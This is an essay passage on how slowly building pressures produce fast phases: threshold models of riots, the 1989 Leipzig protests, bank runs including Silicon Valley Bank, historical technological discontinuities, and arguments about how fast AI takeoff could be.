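In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a personal threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. (This is different from the threshold at m = 1.) Someone with a personal threshold of 0 will riot even if nobody else does, and someone with a personal threshold of 99 will join only after 99 others have.

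Suppose there are 100 people in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person at 0 breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person at 1, two are enough for the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person at 1 is replaced by someone at 2, the person at 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

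Each new rioter in the first crowd brings in exactly one more, so m is 1 throughout, but in the second crowd m is 0 at the first step. The value of m depends on how many people have thresholds just above the current number of rioters, and those people haven't yet done anything to reveal their thresholds.

Evenly spaced thresholds are contrived, but Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation while keeping the average fixed, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached about 12.2.

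In his equation, the number rioting in the next round equals the number of people whose thresholds are no higher than the number rioting now. With a standard deviation of 12, the riot stalls at four people. With a standard deviation of 13, the numbers in successive rounds are 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 16, 23, 45, 94 and 100. This riot grows by only one or two people a round until it reaches 12, and four rounds later nearly everyone has joined. In the first few rounds, an observer would have trouble telling it from the riot that stalls.

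Chance can also decide the outcome. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where people's thresholds are evenly spaced. In about half of these crowds, at most one person riots, because someone needed at the start of the sequence is missing.

### Hidden preferences

Under a dictatorship, people have good reason to hide how ready they are to rebel. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguished what people privately think of their government from what they say about it in public. In his model, people gain by supporting whichever side looks stronger, but professing views they don't hold causes them psychological discomfort. The government's strongest critics switch to the opposition first, and its sincere supporters hold out longest. Each switch makes the opposition look larger, so more people find it worthwhile to switch.

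A widely disliked government can therefore seem secure until a minor event starts the switching. Kuran collected examples of people badly misjudging how secure a government was. In Switzerland early in 1917, Lenin predicted that his generation would die before the revolution came, and the Tsar fell within weeks. A CIA study in September 1977 found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against the Shah, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

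Kuran also explained why such revolutions seem inevitable afterwards. Once a government has fallen, people speak freely about grievances they used to hide, so historians can find plenty of causes that nobody could see at the time.

### Leipzig in the autumn of 1989

Kuran presented his paper in March 1988, so he could not have designed the theory to fit the collapse of communism in eastern Europe the following year. East Germany is a good test because its government had looked so stable. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) recounts that half a million people took part in a revolt in June 1953, which the authorities put down violently. There were no mass demonstrations for the next 36 years. Then people marched in Leipzig on thirteen consecutive Mondays, starting on 25 September 1989. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell three days later.

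The growth surprised even the organised opposition. Pollack (2019) describes a meeting on 24 September at which Leipzig's opposition groups and leaders of new civil rights organisations agreed to meet again on 22 October. One leading figure expected the new organisations to grow slowly and perhaps to work underground for a long time. By 22 October, Erich Honecker, who had led the country for 18 years, had resigned.

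Nobody counted the crowds properly. The local museum's pages *September 25, 1989*, *October 2, 1989* and *October 9, 1989* give the commonly repeated figures for the first three Mondays. The figures for the next two come from European History Online's *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig, 1989* and German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*. Other estimates differ widely, including those in two press reports from the time, the Los Angeles Times' *E. Germans Hold Big Protests* and The Harvard Crimson's *Half-Million in Leipzig Demand Reforms* (1989).

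| Monday in 1989 | Common or scholarly figure | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000 | |
| 2 October | Up to 20,000 | |
| 9 October | 70,000 | 124,500 to 166,000 (Opp) |
| 16 October | 120,000 | |
| 23 October | 250,000 | More than 100,000 (Los Angeles Times) |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 (Lohmann) | 500,000 (The Harvard Crimson) |

The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp traced the most famous of these numbers, the 70,000 of 9 October, to a conversation in a church office. An opposition member quoted in *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹* (Opp, 2012) recalled that four of them were sitting there when journalists telephoned for a figure. One said 50,000, another said 90,000, and they settled on something in between. Opp and a colleague later measured the area the crowd had filled and estimated from photographs that it held three or four people per square metre, which gives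 the higher range in the table. In a survey a year after the event, 26% of Leipzigers said they had been there, which implies roughly 130,000 people. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement suggests that 70,000 is much too low.

The steady weekly rise in the reported figures is also suspect. The same group supplied the figures for later Mondays, and one member recalled that their contact in Berlin always told them the number had to be higher than the week before. Still, the crowds clearly grew from thousands to hundreds of thousands within six weeks.

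By the commonly cited figures, the crowd grew fourteenfold in the two weeks to 9 October, doubling every 3.7 days. That is about as fast as early Covid-19, even though people could respond to one Monday's crowd only on the following Monday. Over the next four weeks the crowd grew only about fourfold, or roughly doubled if Opp's estimate for 9 October is right. Leipzig had 530,000 inhabitants, so by then there were fewer people left who might join.

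The danger was also falling, so the timing of the growth matters. *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig* (Schneider, 1990) describes how the authorities expected violence on 9 October and prepared for it, but the police held back. Berliner Zeitung's *Peaceful Revolution* (2025) dates the end of serious risk to 17 October, when the party press first reported a demonstration in neutral terms. The protests grew fastest before that date, which supports the idea that people joined because others had, and were not simply waiting until it was safe. The departure of tens of thousands of people for the West that summer also encouraged those who stayed to protest.

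People also responded more to some protesters than to others. Buggle, Deter and Lange (2025), in *Networks of Dissent*, traced the careers of more than 1,600 Protestant pastors to see which towns had personal links. Protest was up to 4.9 percentage points more likely to spread between linked towns in a given week. To rule out that rebellious pastors had chosen rebellious towns, they looked at links formed in first jobs, which the church usually assigned. They estimated that without these networks East Germany would have had about 380 protests in ten weeks instead of 566. Granovetter's basic model leaves out such ties, since everyone in it responds equally to everyone else.

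In his model, people also never leave the crowd once they have joined. Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) studies 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 and argues that the crowds revealed to onlookers how bad the regime was. Once that was widely known, people had less reason to march, and the demonstrations slowly died out.

### Why each depositor is right to run

Depositors can bring down a bank without secretly disliking it. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained why in 1983, in what is still the standard model of bank runs. A bank lets people withdraw their money at any time but invests it in things that pay off only after years. This is useful because most people don't know when they will need their savings. It also means the bank can't pay everyone at once.

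Diamond later illustrated the model with numbers. A hundred people deposit $1 each in a bank, which invests the money. Each dollar invested returns $1 if the bank cashes it in early and $2 if it waits. The bank pays $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share what is left. Normally 25 people need their money early. They receive $32, and the remaining $68 grows to $136, or $1.81 for each of the 75 who waited. Since $1.81 is more than $1.28, nobody else has a reason to withdraw early.

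Now suppose a depositor expects 60 people to withdraw. The bank would have to pay them $76.80, and the remaining $23.20 would grow to only $46.40, or $1.16 for each person who waited, so it is better to withdraw and take the $1.28. Waiting stops being worthwhile at 57 withdrawals. If all the depositors expect more than that, they all try to withdraw, and the bank runs out of money after paying 78 of them. The other 22 get nothing, although the investments were sound and would have paid everyone in full.

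The same bank with the same depositors can have a run or avoid one, and Diamond and Dybvig's model doesn't determine which will happen. They wrote that anything that made people expect a run could start one, even sunspots. They also showed that deposit insurance can prevent runs, because people who know they will be paid whatever happens have no reason to hurry to withdraw their money.

### Silicon Valley Bank

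Deposit insurance in the United States covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and about 94% of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above that limit. Its customers were mostly technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, whose value fell as interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, its published accounts showed that the losses it had not yet had to recognise were nearly as large as its capital.

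Deposits fell slowly at first, from about $198 billion in March 2022 to $173 billion in December. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. On Thursday customers withdrew about $42 billion, far more than in the last nine months of 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, the bank expected them to withdraw about $100 billion more on Friday, but regulators closed it that morning.

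The review compared this with Washington Mutual, a larger bank that failed in 2008 after depositors withdrew $19 billion in 16 days. It suggested that social media, closely connected depositors and easier electronic withdrawals had changed how fast a bank run can happen.

Social media probably played some part in the 2023 bank runs. A 2023 study by Anthony Cookson and four co-authors found that banks with more exposure to Twitter before the run lost more of their stock market value during it, especially if they had large bond losses and many uninsured deposits. But share prices are only indirect evidence about withdrawals. The economist Jonathan Rose compared the 2023 runs with earlier ones and put more weight on who the depositors were than on social media. Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, lost about 30% of its deposits in ten days in 1984, before smartphones, because large depositors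 could already move money electronically.

Rose's explanation seems stronger, since customers of other banks also had phones and Twitter but mostly left their money in place. At Silicon Valley Bank, the ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion, and a single venture capital fund could advise dozens of companies to leave on the same morning. A fairly small number of people made the decisions, whereas trading programs did much of the selling in the flash crash of 2010. The connections between these people raised m, because one withdrawal prompted many others, and shortened T, because the news reached them within minutes.

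### How well do these theories predict?

Before a revolution or bank run, the slow build-up is in people's personal thresholds for protesting or withdrawing their money, which nobody can observe directly. East Germany was quiet for 36 years, and Silicon Valley Bank's deposits shrank gradually for nine months, but neither record showed how close a revolution or run was. Fermi could estimate the critical size of his pile because the neutron count rose in a regular way as he approached it. There is no similar measurement for a crowd, because the people who will decide whether a protest spreads have not yet acted. Anyone using steady progress to judge how near AI research is to a threshold may have the same problem.

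Critics object that these theories explain sudden change much better than they predict it. Hidden discontent can explain a revolution in a calm country, and a shortage of people willing to go first can explain continued calm, so either outcome fits the theory. Kuran accepts that such revolutions are hard to foresee and says his theory implies this, but each new surprise is only weak evidence for a theory that allows for surprises.

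Evidence gathered afterwards doesn't help much. Opp's survey also asked Leipzigers whether they had believed their own participation would make a difference, and many said they had. Lohmann objected that they were answering a year later, when they knew the protests had succeeded.

Researchers can sometimes measure hidden opinion beforehand. In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half of them get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages is an estimate of the share who agree with it. Timothy Frye and three colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 and found that about 80% supported Vladimir Putin, within ten percentage points of the share who said so when asked directly. The method tests whether people are hiding their views, but it doesn't measure how many others would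 have to protest before a given person joined in.

Real crowds may also be less sensitive to their exact mix of people than the crowds in Granovetter's model. When Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a little randomness to how individuals behave in the model, the outcome depended less on that mix and so became more predictable. If a few people sometimes act before their personal threshold is reached, a single gap in the sequence of thresholds no longer stops everyone with a higher threshold from joining.

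For banks, at least, it is possible to tell which are vulnerable. Erica Jiang and three co-authors calculated that about 10% of American banks had larger unrecognised losses than Silicon Valley Bank, but only 1% relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. Anyone who had combined the two measures in February 2023 would have put Silicon Valley Bank near the top of a list of banks at risk. Predicting when the run would happen was much harder. Using records of payments between banks, Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner found that 22 banks suffered runs that March, and two of them failed. Depositors stayed at many other banks that were in equally poor condition.

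## How typical are these cases?

The table compares the cases described so far, which have little in common except a fast phase. Each discovery period runs from one research landmark to another, because none of these fields has an agreed beginning or end.

| Case | Years of discovery | Trigger | Generation time | Accumulated stock | What ended the fast phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1896–1942 | Material passes the threshold | About 10 nanoseconds | Uranium or plutonium nuclei | The bomb blew itself apart |
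| Covid-19 | 1840–1927 (germ theory to epidemic theory) | First lasting chain of infections | About 5 days | People without immunity | Precautions, lockdowns and later immunity |
| Slammer worm | Late 1940s–2002 | Release on 25 January 2003 | About 12 seconds | Unpatched machines | Congested networks, then a lack of targets |
| Flash crash | 2010–2016, partly still disputed | Probably one large sale | Seconds or less, and not constant | Standing buy orders | A trading pause and returning buyers |
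| Leipzig protests | 1978–1989 | March of 25 September 1989 | One week | People privately willing to protest | Few people left to join |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 1983 (Diamond and Dybvig's model) | Announcement of losses on 8 March 2023 | Minutes or hours, never measured | Uninsured deposits | Regulators closed the bank |

Of the cases in the table, only fission and worms needed people who knew how to start them, as advanced AI does. Epidemics, bank runs and revolutions are much older than the theories about them, and economists could start explaining the flash crash only after it was over. So only two cases resemble AI in this respect, which is a very small sample.

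### Chosen for their speed

Every case in the table was chosen because it has a fast phase. Suppose a thousand phenomena each took decades to understand and six of them then moved quickly. Anyone searching for fast phenomena would find those six, and would find the same six if they were the only phenomena that had ever taken decades to understand. We therefore can't infer from the table whether a fast phase follows slow discovery every time or about once in 170 times.

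To estimate that share, someone would have to choose phenomena by how long they took to understand, and only then look up how fast each one unfolded. Nobody seems to have done this.

Selection also affects which example of each kind becomes well known. Slammer is famous, but the worms of the 1990s mostly spread slowly or not at all. Silicon Valley Bank failed in two days, but 20 of the 22 banks that had runs that month survived. A list of typical worms and bank runs would look much less dramatic.

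Fission alone is still enough to refute a strong version of the argument from seventy years of AI research, in which whatever takes decades to discover must also act slowly. But these cases can't show that slow discovery makes a fast phase likely.

### Slow and fast in four combinations

Discovery and dynamics can each be slow or fast, and history has examples of all four combinations. For a technology, "dynamics" here means how quickly it spread or improved once it worked.

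| | Slow dynamics | Fast dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow discovery** | Electrification | Nuclear fission |
| **Fast discovery** | High-temperature superconductors | X-rays |

Electricity was slow in both respects. Alessandro Volta made the first battery in 1800, Michael Faraday found the principle of the generator in 1831, and Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about two more decades to reach half. A factory built around one steam engine, with shafts and belts carrying its power to every floor, gained little from just replacing the engine with an electric motor. The large gains came from new buildings with a motor on each machine, which owners rarely put up while the old building was still useful.

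Wilhelm Röntgen noticed X-rays in Würzburg in November 1895 and announced them at the end of December. By February doctors in several countries were using them to look at broken bones and find needles and bullets. The use of X-rays spread quickly because physics laboratories all over the world had already accumulated the necessary glass tubes and high-voltage coils for other experiments, much as unpatched computers had accumulated before the Slammer worm was released.

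The X-ray example also shows how much the labels depend on the chosen starting date. Röntgen's discovery took only weeks, but physicists had been passing electricity through such tubes since the 1850s. If we counted from then, the discovery would have taken about forty years, and X-rays would belong in the same category as fission. "Fast" is just as imprecise, since it covers weeks for X-rays and less than a microsecond for a bomb.

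One example in each box shows that slow discovery is compatible with fast or slow dynamics, but not how often each combination occurs. Finding that out would require counting cases.

### A count of sudden jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has counted a closely related kind of event, discontinuities (sudden jumps) in the history of technology. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the group collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused such a jump, such as the cotton gin. It then looked for a measure that each invention might have changed and for historical data on that measure.

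The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention has now raised it to 800. That 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called jumps of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and bigger ones "large", and used "substantial" for both. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly broke with a trend that had been regular enough to extrapolate.

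They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events accounted for all of those. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in about 2650 BC
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables (two events)
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
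- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- YBCO, a ceramic superconductor

Some of these jumps came from steady progress that did not show in the records until it passed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. The first to do so, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Missiles brought a similar jump, because one that coasts most of the way across an ocean has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to reach the other side. Grace thinks that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted that jump.

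Few of the ten events started anything like a fast phase. Pyramid building surged for about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades.

An epidemic would not appear in the study, because case numbers climb through every doubling, while a discontinuity is a single step. The study is therefore mainly evidence about what Garfinkel calls sudden emergence.

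Discontinuities and fast phases may still be connected. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed their rate of progress sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. If that pattern is real, a discontinuity is a sign that more fast progress will follow. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

### Nuclear weapons and superconductors

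Fission is the only case that appears both in the first table and among the ten events. The study measured explosives by relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to do the same work as one unit weight of the explosive. Relative effectiveness rose from about 0.5 to 2 over the roughly one thousand years between gunpowder and the best chemical explosives of the Second World War. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500.

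A fourfold rise in a thousand years is one doubling every 500 years. At that rate, going from 2 to 4,500 would take just over eleven doublings, or about 5,600 years. The more exact data in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* give about 7,000 years. Other ways of extrapolating the trend still give more than 3,000 years, so the jump is very large by all of these methods.

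AI Impacts attributes the jump to nuclear reactions releasing much more energy than chemical ones. That energy doesn't depend on how fast the chain reaction runs. A uranium nucleus releases the same amount when it splits in a power station, where the fuel lasts for years. The size of the jump and the speed of the explosion therefore have different physical causes. A process could have either without the other, so the nuclear case is weak evidence that big jumps and fast phases go together.

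The jump also disappears when explosive power is measured per dollar. In 2014 dollars, each additional bomb cost roughly $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent by 1946, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. These estimates are rough, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but they show no clear gain from nuclear weapons.

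AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hardest for small improvements there. That is plausible, but cost per ton leaves out something else an air force wants, which is the ability to carry the equivalent of 20,000 tons of TNT in one aircraft.

The discovery of high-temperature superconductors was a jump without a fast phase. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, mercury, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, or about 4 degrees above absolute zero. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts progress from 1911 to 1986 at 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists thought theory ruled out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 a new kind of ceramic reached 35 kelvin, and the following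 year YBCO, a related material, reached 93. That 58-kelvin rise would have taken about 140 years at the old rate.

The record then rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year, fourteen times as fast as before. At that rate, some material would have been superconducting at room temperature by about 2021. Instead the record at normal pressure reached 133 kelvin in 1993 and stayed there for more than thirty years. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, raised it to 151. They squeezed the record-holding material to more than 100,000 times atmospheric pressure, cooled it and released the pressure suddenly, which trapped it in an unusual state. The gain is fragile, since one sample's superconducting limit fell from 147 kelvin to 143 when they let it warm to room temperature.

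The 1987 rush to find new superconductors involved some feedback, since each new material gave researchers similar ones to try. But the promising variations ran out within a few years, and a better superconductor does little to help anyone find the next one.

Practical use of high-temperature superconductors has been slower still. In Scientific American's *The “Woodstock of Physics” Is Finally Living Up to Its Promise*, a physicist who kept working on these materials recalls the excitement of a 1987 conference and says the expected revolution did not happen. Molodyk and Larbalestier (2023), in *The prospects of high-temperature superconductors*, still saw cost as the barrier to widespread use.

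### How far to trust the base rate

Of the 38 trends, 32% had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The average trend had about one per thousand years, and these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress. AI Impacts warns against taking the 32% as the chance that a technology will jump. Its researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the figure is a loose upper limit. They also expected to have made many small errors, because they kept finding and correcting them.

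The results depend on how researchers extend each trend. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that fits that growth. The results also depend on what researchers measure. The first transatlantic cable was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

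Because the study measures jumps in years of progress, it can also miss large jumps in fast-moving fields such as AI. On the rough trend for explosives, a ten-year discontinuity would have been an improvement of only 1.4%, but in a field where performance doubles every year it would have to be a thousandfold improvement. The study found no ten-year discontinuity in either of its two measures of AI, chess ratings and errors in recognising images, partly because both were already improving quickly and the data on images covered only two earlier years.

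A less selective sample gives a lower rate. Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about sudden jumps. After reading briefly about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the jumps looked big (24% of the list). Sempere assumed a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for "large and robust", which gives a rate of roughly 10%. But Sempere thought the test was too strict, because it excludes jumps that probably happened but left poor records, such as the fall in book prices after Gutenberg began printing in Europe.

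Someone familiar with AI Impacts' investigation compared the two lists in a reply. Eight of Sempere's 50 technologies were also in the AI Impacts study, and Sempere had marked seven of them as big jumps. AI Impacts had confirmed three of those seven, all large and robust. If the same share held for all twelve of Sempere's big jumps, about five of the 50 technologies would pass the test, again 10%. But seven is a tiny sample, and a broad heading such as "robotics" covers many technologies, so the rate for any one of them could be much lower.

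In another reply to Sempere, a commenter rejected the whole exercise, arguing that almost anything looks continuous with enough hindsight and enough measures. Even the coronavirus pandemic does, since the number of cases followed a smooth curve. The commenter thought the important question was whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. Large ships, for example, improved gradually in Europe but were a shock to the Aztecs. This is a good objection to using the study to judge how much warning people would have, but it matters less for the study's own question of how far a trend can be trusted.

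AI Impacts has also changed its view. In 2018, its page on discontinuities around AGI called the base rate "extremely low", based on about five verified examples. After the larger count, Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". It seems reasonable to estimate that about one technology in ten has a large, clear jump at some point in its history. The chance of a jump in any particular year, such as the year AI reaches human level, is far smaller unless something about that year makes a jump more likely.

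### Why most feedback loops stay small

A feedback loop could produce a fast takeoff without any discontinuity, but AI Impacts points out that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast enough or far enough to dominate events. For decades, engineers have used computers to design better computers. Power stations supply the factories that make parts for power stations. Printed books helped more people learn to read, and those readers bought more books. Yet Europe's output of books took about 43 years to double after the invention of printing, compared with 104 years before it. On this argument, AI's potential to help improve AI does not by itself make a fast takeoff likely.

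The historical cases suggest what would make a loop exceptional. First, m has to be above 1. Many real loops are too weak for this. An improvement in design software, for example, may lead to a few more improvements before the gains stop, which is useful but not explosive.

A loop with m above 1 can still be too slow to matter. If m is 2 and the generation time is ten years, a millionfold increase takes two centuries. Over that period, wars, new inventions and changes of taste will probably have more effect than the loop. Factory electrification was slow in this way because each round of gains had to wait for new buildings.

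The loop must also be able to go through many doublings before it saturates, because a loop that stops after two has little effect, however quickly it gets there. A fission bomb can go through about 80. The Slammer worm went through about 16 before it ran out of machines to infect, and the Leipzig crowds doubled about six times between the first march and the largest. The record temperature for superconductors doubled less than twice between 1986 and 1993.

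The last condition is that nobody can stop the process in time. Fermi could easily stop his pile, but network administrators had no chance of stopping Slammer.

A loop that easily meets one of these conditions may fail another, which helps explain why so few loops take over. AI Impacts said it would find the case for an intelligence explosion strong if someone gave good reasons to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop in AI research, or if models based on measured relationships predicted very rapid growth. In 2018 it knew of no such arguments. Researchers have since begun taking measurements inside AI companies.

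Base rates from the history of technology may also be a poor guide here because people made every advance in the AI Impacts study, at the speed at which people can think, build and run experiments. If AI systems took over much of that work, the generation time of research could change. Sempere started from the 10% figure and raised it to about 30% for AI, but admitted that this adjustment was not principled and added that such probabilities might apply only while humans are doing the research.

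## What has been argued from the slow pace of AI research?

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same seventy years of AI research. Some expect progress beyond human level to be slow because progress so far has been slow. Others reply that a process can approach a threshold slowly and then move very fast once past it. Another argument is that slow research could make a takeoff faster, because computers keep improving while researchers look for a missing idea.

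### Slow research, slow takeoff

Written out in full, the first argument runs as follows:

1. AI research has made slow progress for about seventy years.
2. Going from human-level AI to AI far beyond it will take more research of the same kind, and that research won't go much faster.
3. So the takeoff will be slow.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. The economist Robin Hanson defended something like it in 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff.)

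Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its own tools to improve its tools and plans to continue until it can dominate most industries. He thought the closest real project was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later his team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

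Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project had too little feedback. Throughout the history of technology, tools have improved while the brains using them have kept the same basic design. An AI able to redesign itself would also improve the designer. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Yudkowsky's later example of minds running a million times faster than ours. In 21 hours, they could do as much thinking as one person could between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing. Yudkowsky saw no reason why such minds should still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips.

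Hanson used history to test Yudkowsky's view that changes in how minds work matter most. If that were right, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than anything since, and writing and science should have brought much smaller increases. But the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, and farming probably led to writing, rather than the reverse. He added that an AI might be able to rewrite itself but lack the wisdom to do it usefully.

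Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about more than speed. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson projected from past transitions that the world economy would double every month after the next big innovation. Hanson mainly doubted that one small team, or one AI, could get far ahead of everyone else.

### Estimates of the distance left

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson, who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, guessed that his own area had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. Several colleagues roughly agreed. At that rate the whole distance would take two to four centuries, and he concluded that at least one century probably remained.

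Over the next five years he put the same question to experts in other areas. Their answers varied enormously, and they evidently had different ideas of what human level meant. Wendy Hall said that computer-assisted training had come less than 1% of the way to human level, while Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20%. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as drawing up timetables, had passed human level twenty years earlier. Francesca Rossi, who worked on similar programs, said they had come 10% of the way and that progress was slowing.

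The pace was also changing while Hanson was surveying experts. None reported acceleration before May 2014, but four did between then and July 2016. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolated from the answers Hanson collected and found that the typical subfield would need 372 years to reach human level. The same method gave 36 years for AI Impacts' own larger survey from 2016.

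Both figures assume that progress continues at its past average rate. That assumption was badly wrong for language, where computers would have matched people around 2093 at Cardie's rate. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes GPT-6 as able to solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but still unable to edit his videos.

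Even an accurate estimate of this kind would only give the date when AI reaches human level. Hanson's case for a slow takeoff also relied on an idea he explained in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He asks how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large steps. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one huge breakthrough, that breakthrough has about a 0.5% chance of coming in any given year. If it depends on thousands of small advances, the wait will be close to 200 years, and people will see AI getting closer.

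Hanson thinks the second picture is more accurate, because the most cited papers in every academic field receive only a small fraction of all citations, and because the best locomotives improved in many small steps. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, was a large single advance, but thought it no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

This is reasonable evidence against what Garfinkel calls sudden emergence. It is weaker evidence about the period after human level, because thousands of small advances need not take long if AI systems make them. The citation record shows how human researchers' ideas vary in importance, but not how quickly AI systems could work through them.

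### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives a reason to expect research to slow down even if AI systems do it. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but those that remain are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Thorstad argues that the slowdown comes from the problems themselves, so it would continue if AI systems replaced the people working on them.

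His example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, but chips kept improving at nearly the same pace because companies spent more on research. There were about 21 doublings, so each took about 14% more research than the one before. If AI systems did the research, and twice as much computing power could run twice as many of them, the supply of research would grow much faster than the difficulty. This comparison overstates the AI systems' advantage, since chip research also needs factories and experiments. Still, it shows that diminishing returns slow a process only if effort doesn't grow fast enough to offset them.

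Bottlenecks are another of Thorstad's reasons. If nine-tenths of a job can go faster and the rest can't, the whole job can become at most ten times faster. He expects mining, construction and electricity supply to be hard to speed up. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Patel expects AI research to make as much progress in a single year as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so this would be roughly a sixfold speed-up, which is within the tenfold limit.

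Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and similar measures. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The dispute is partly about which scale measures intelligence, a question nobody has answered well.

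Thorstad's argument is strongest against a takeoff that keeps accelerating for a very long way, and it bears less on how fast the first year would be. He notes that a well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and predicted an infinite population in 2026. The actual figure is a little over eight billion. He grants that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge, but they matter when small losses compound over many rounds of improvement.

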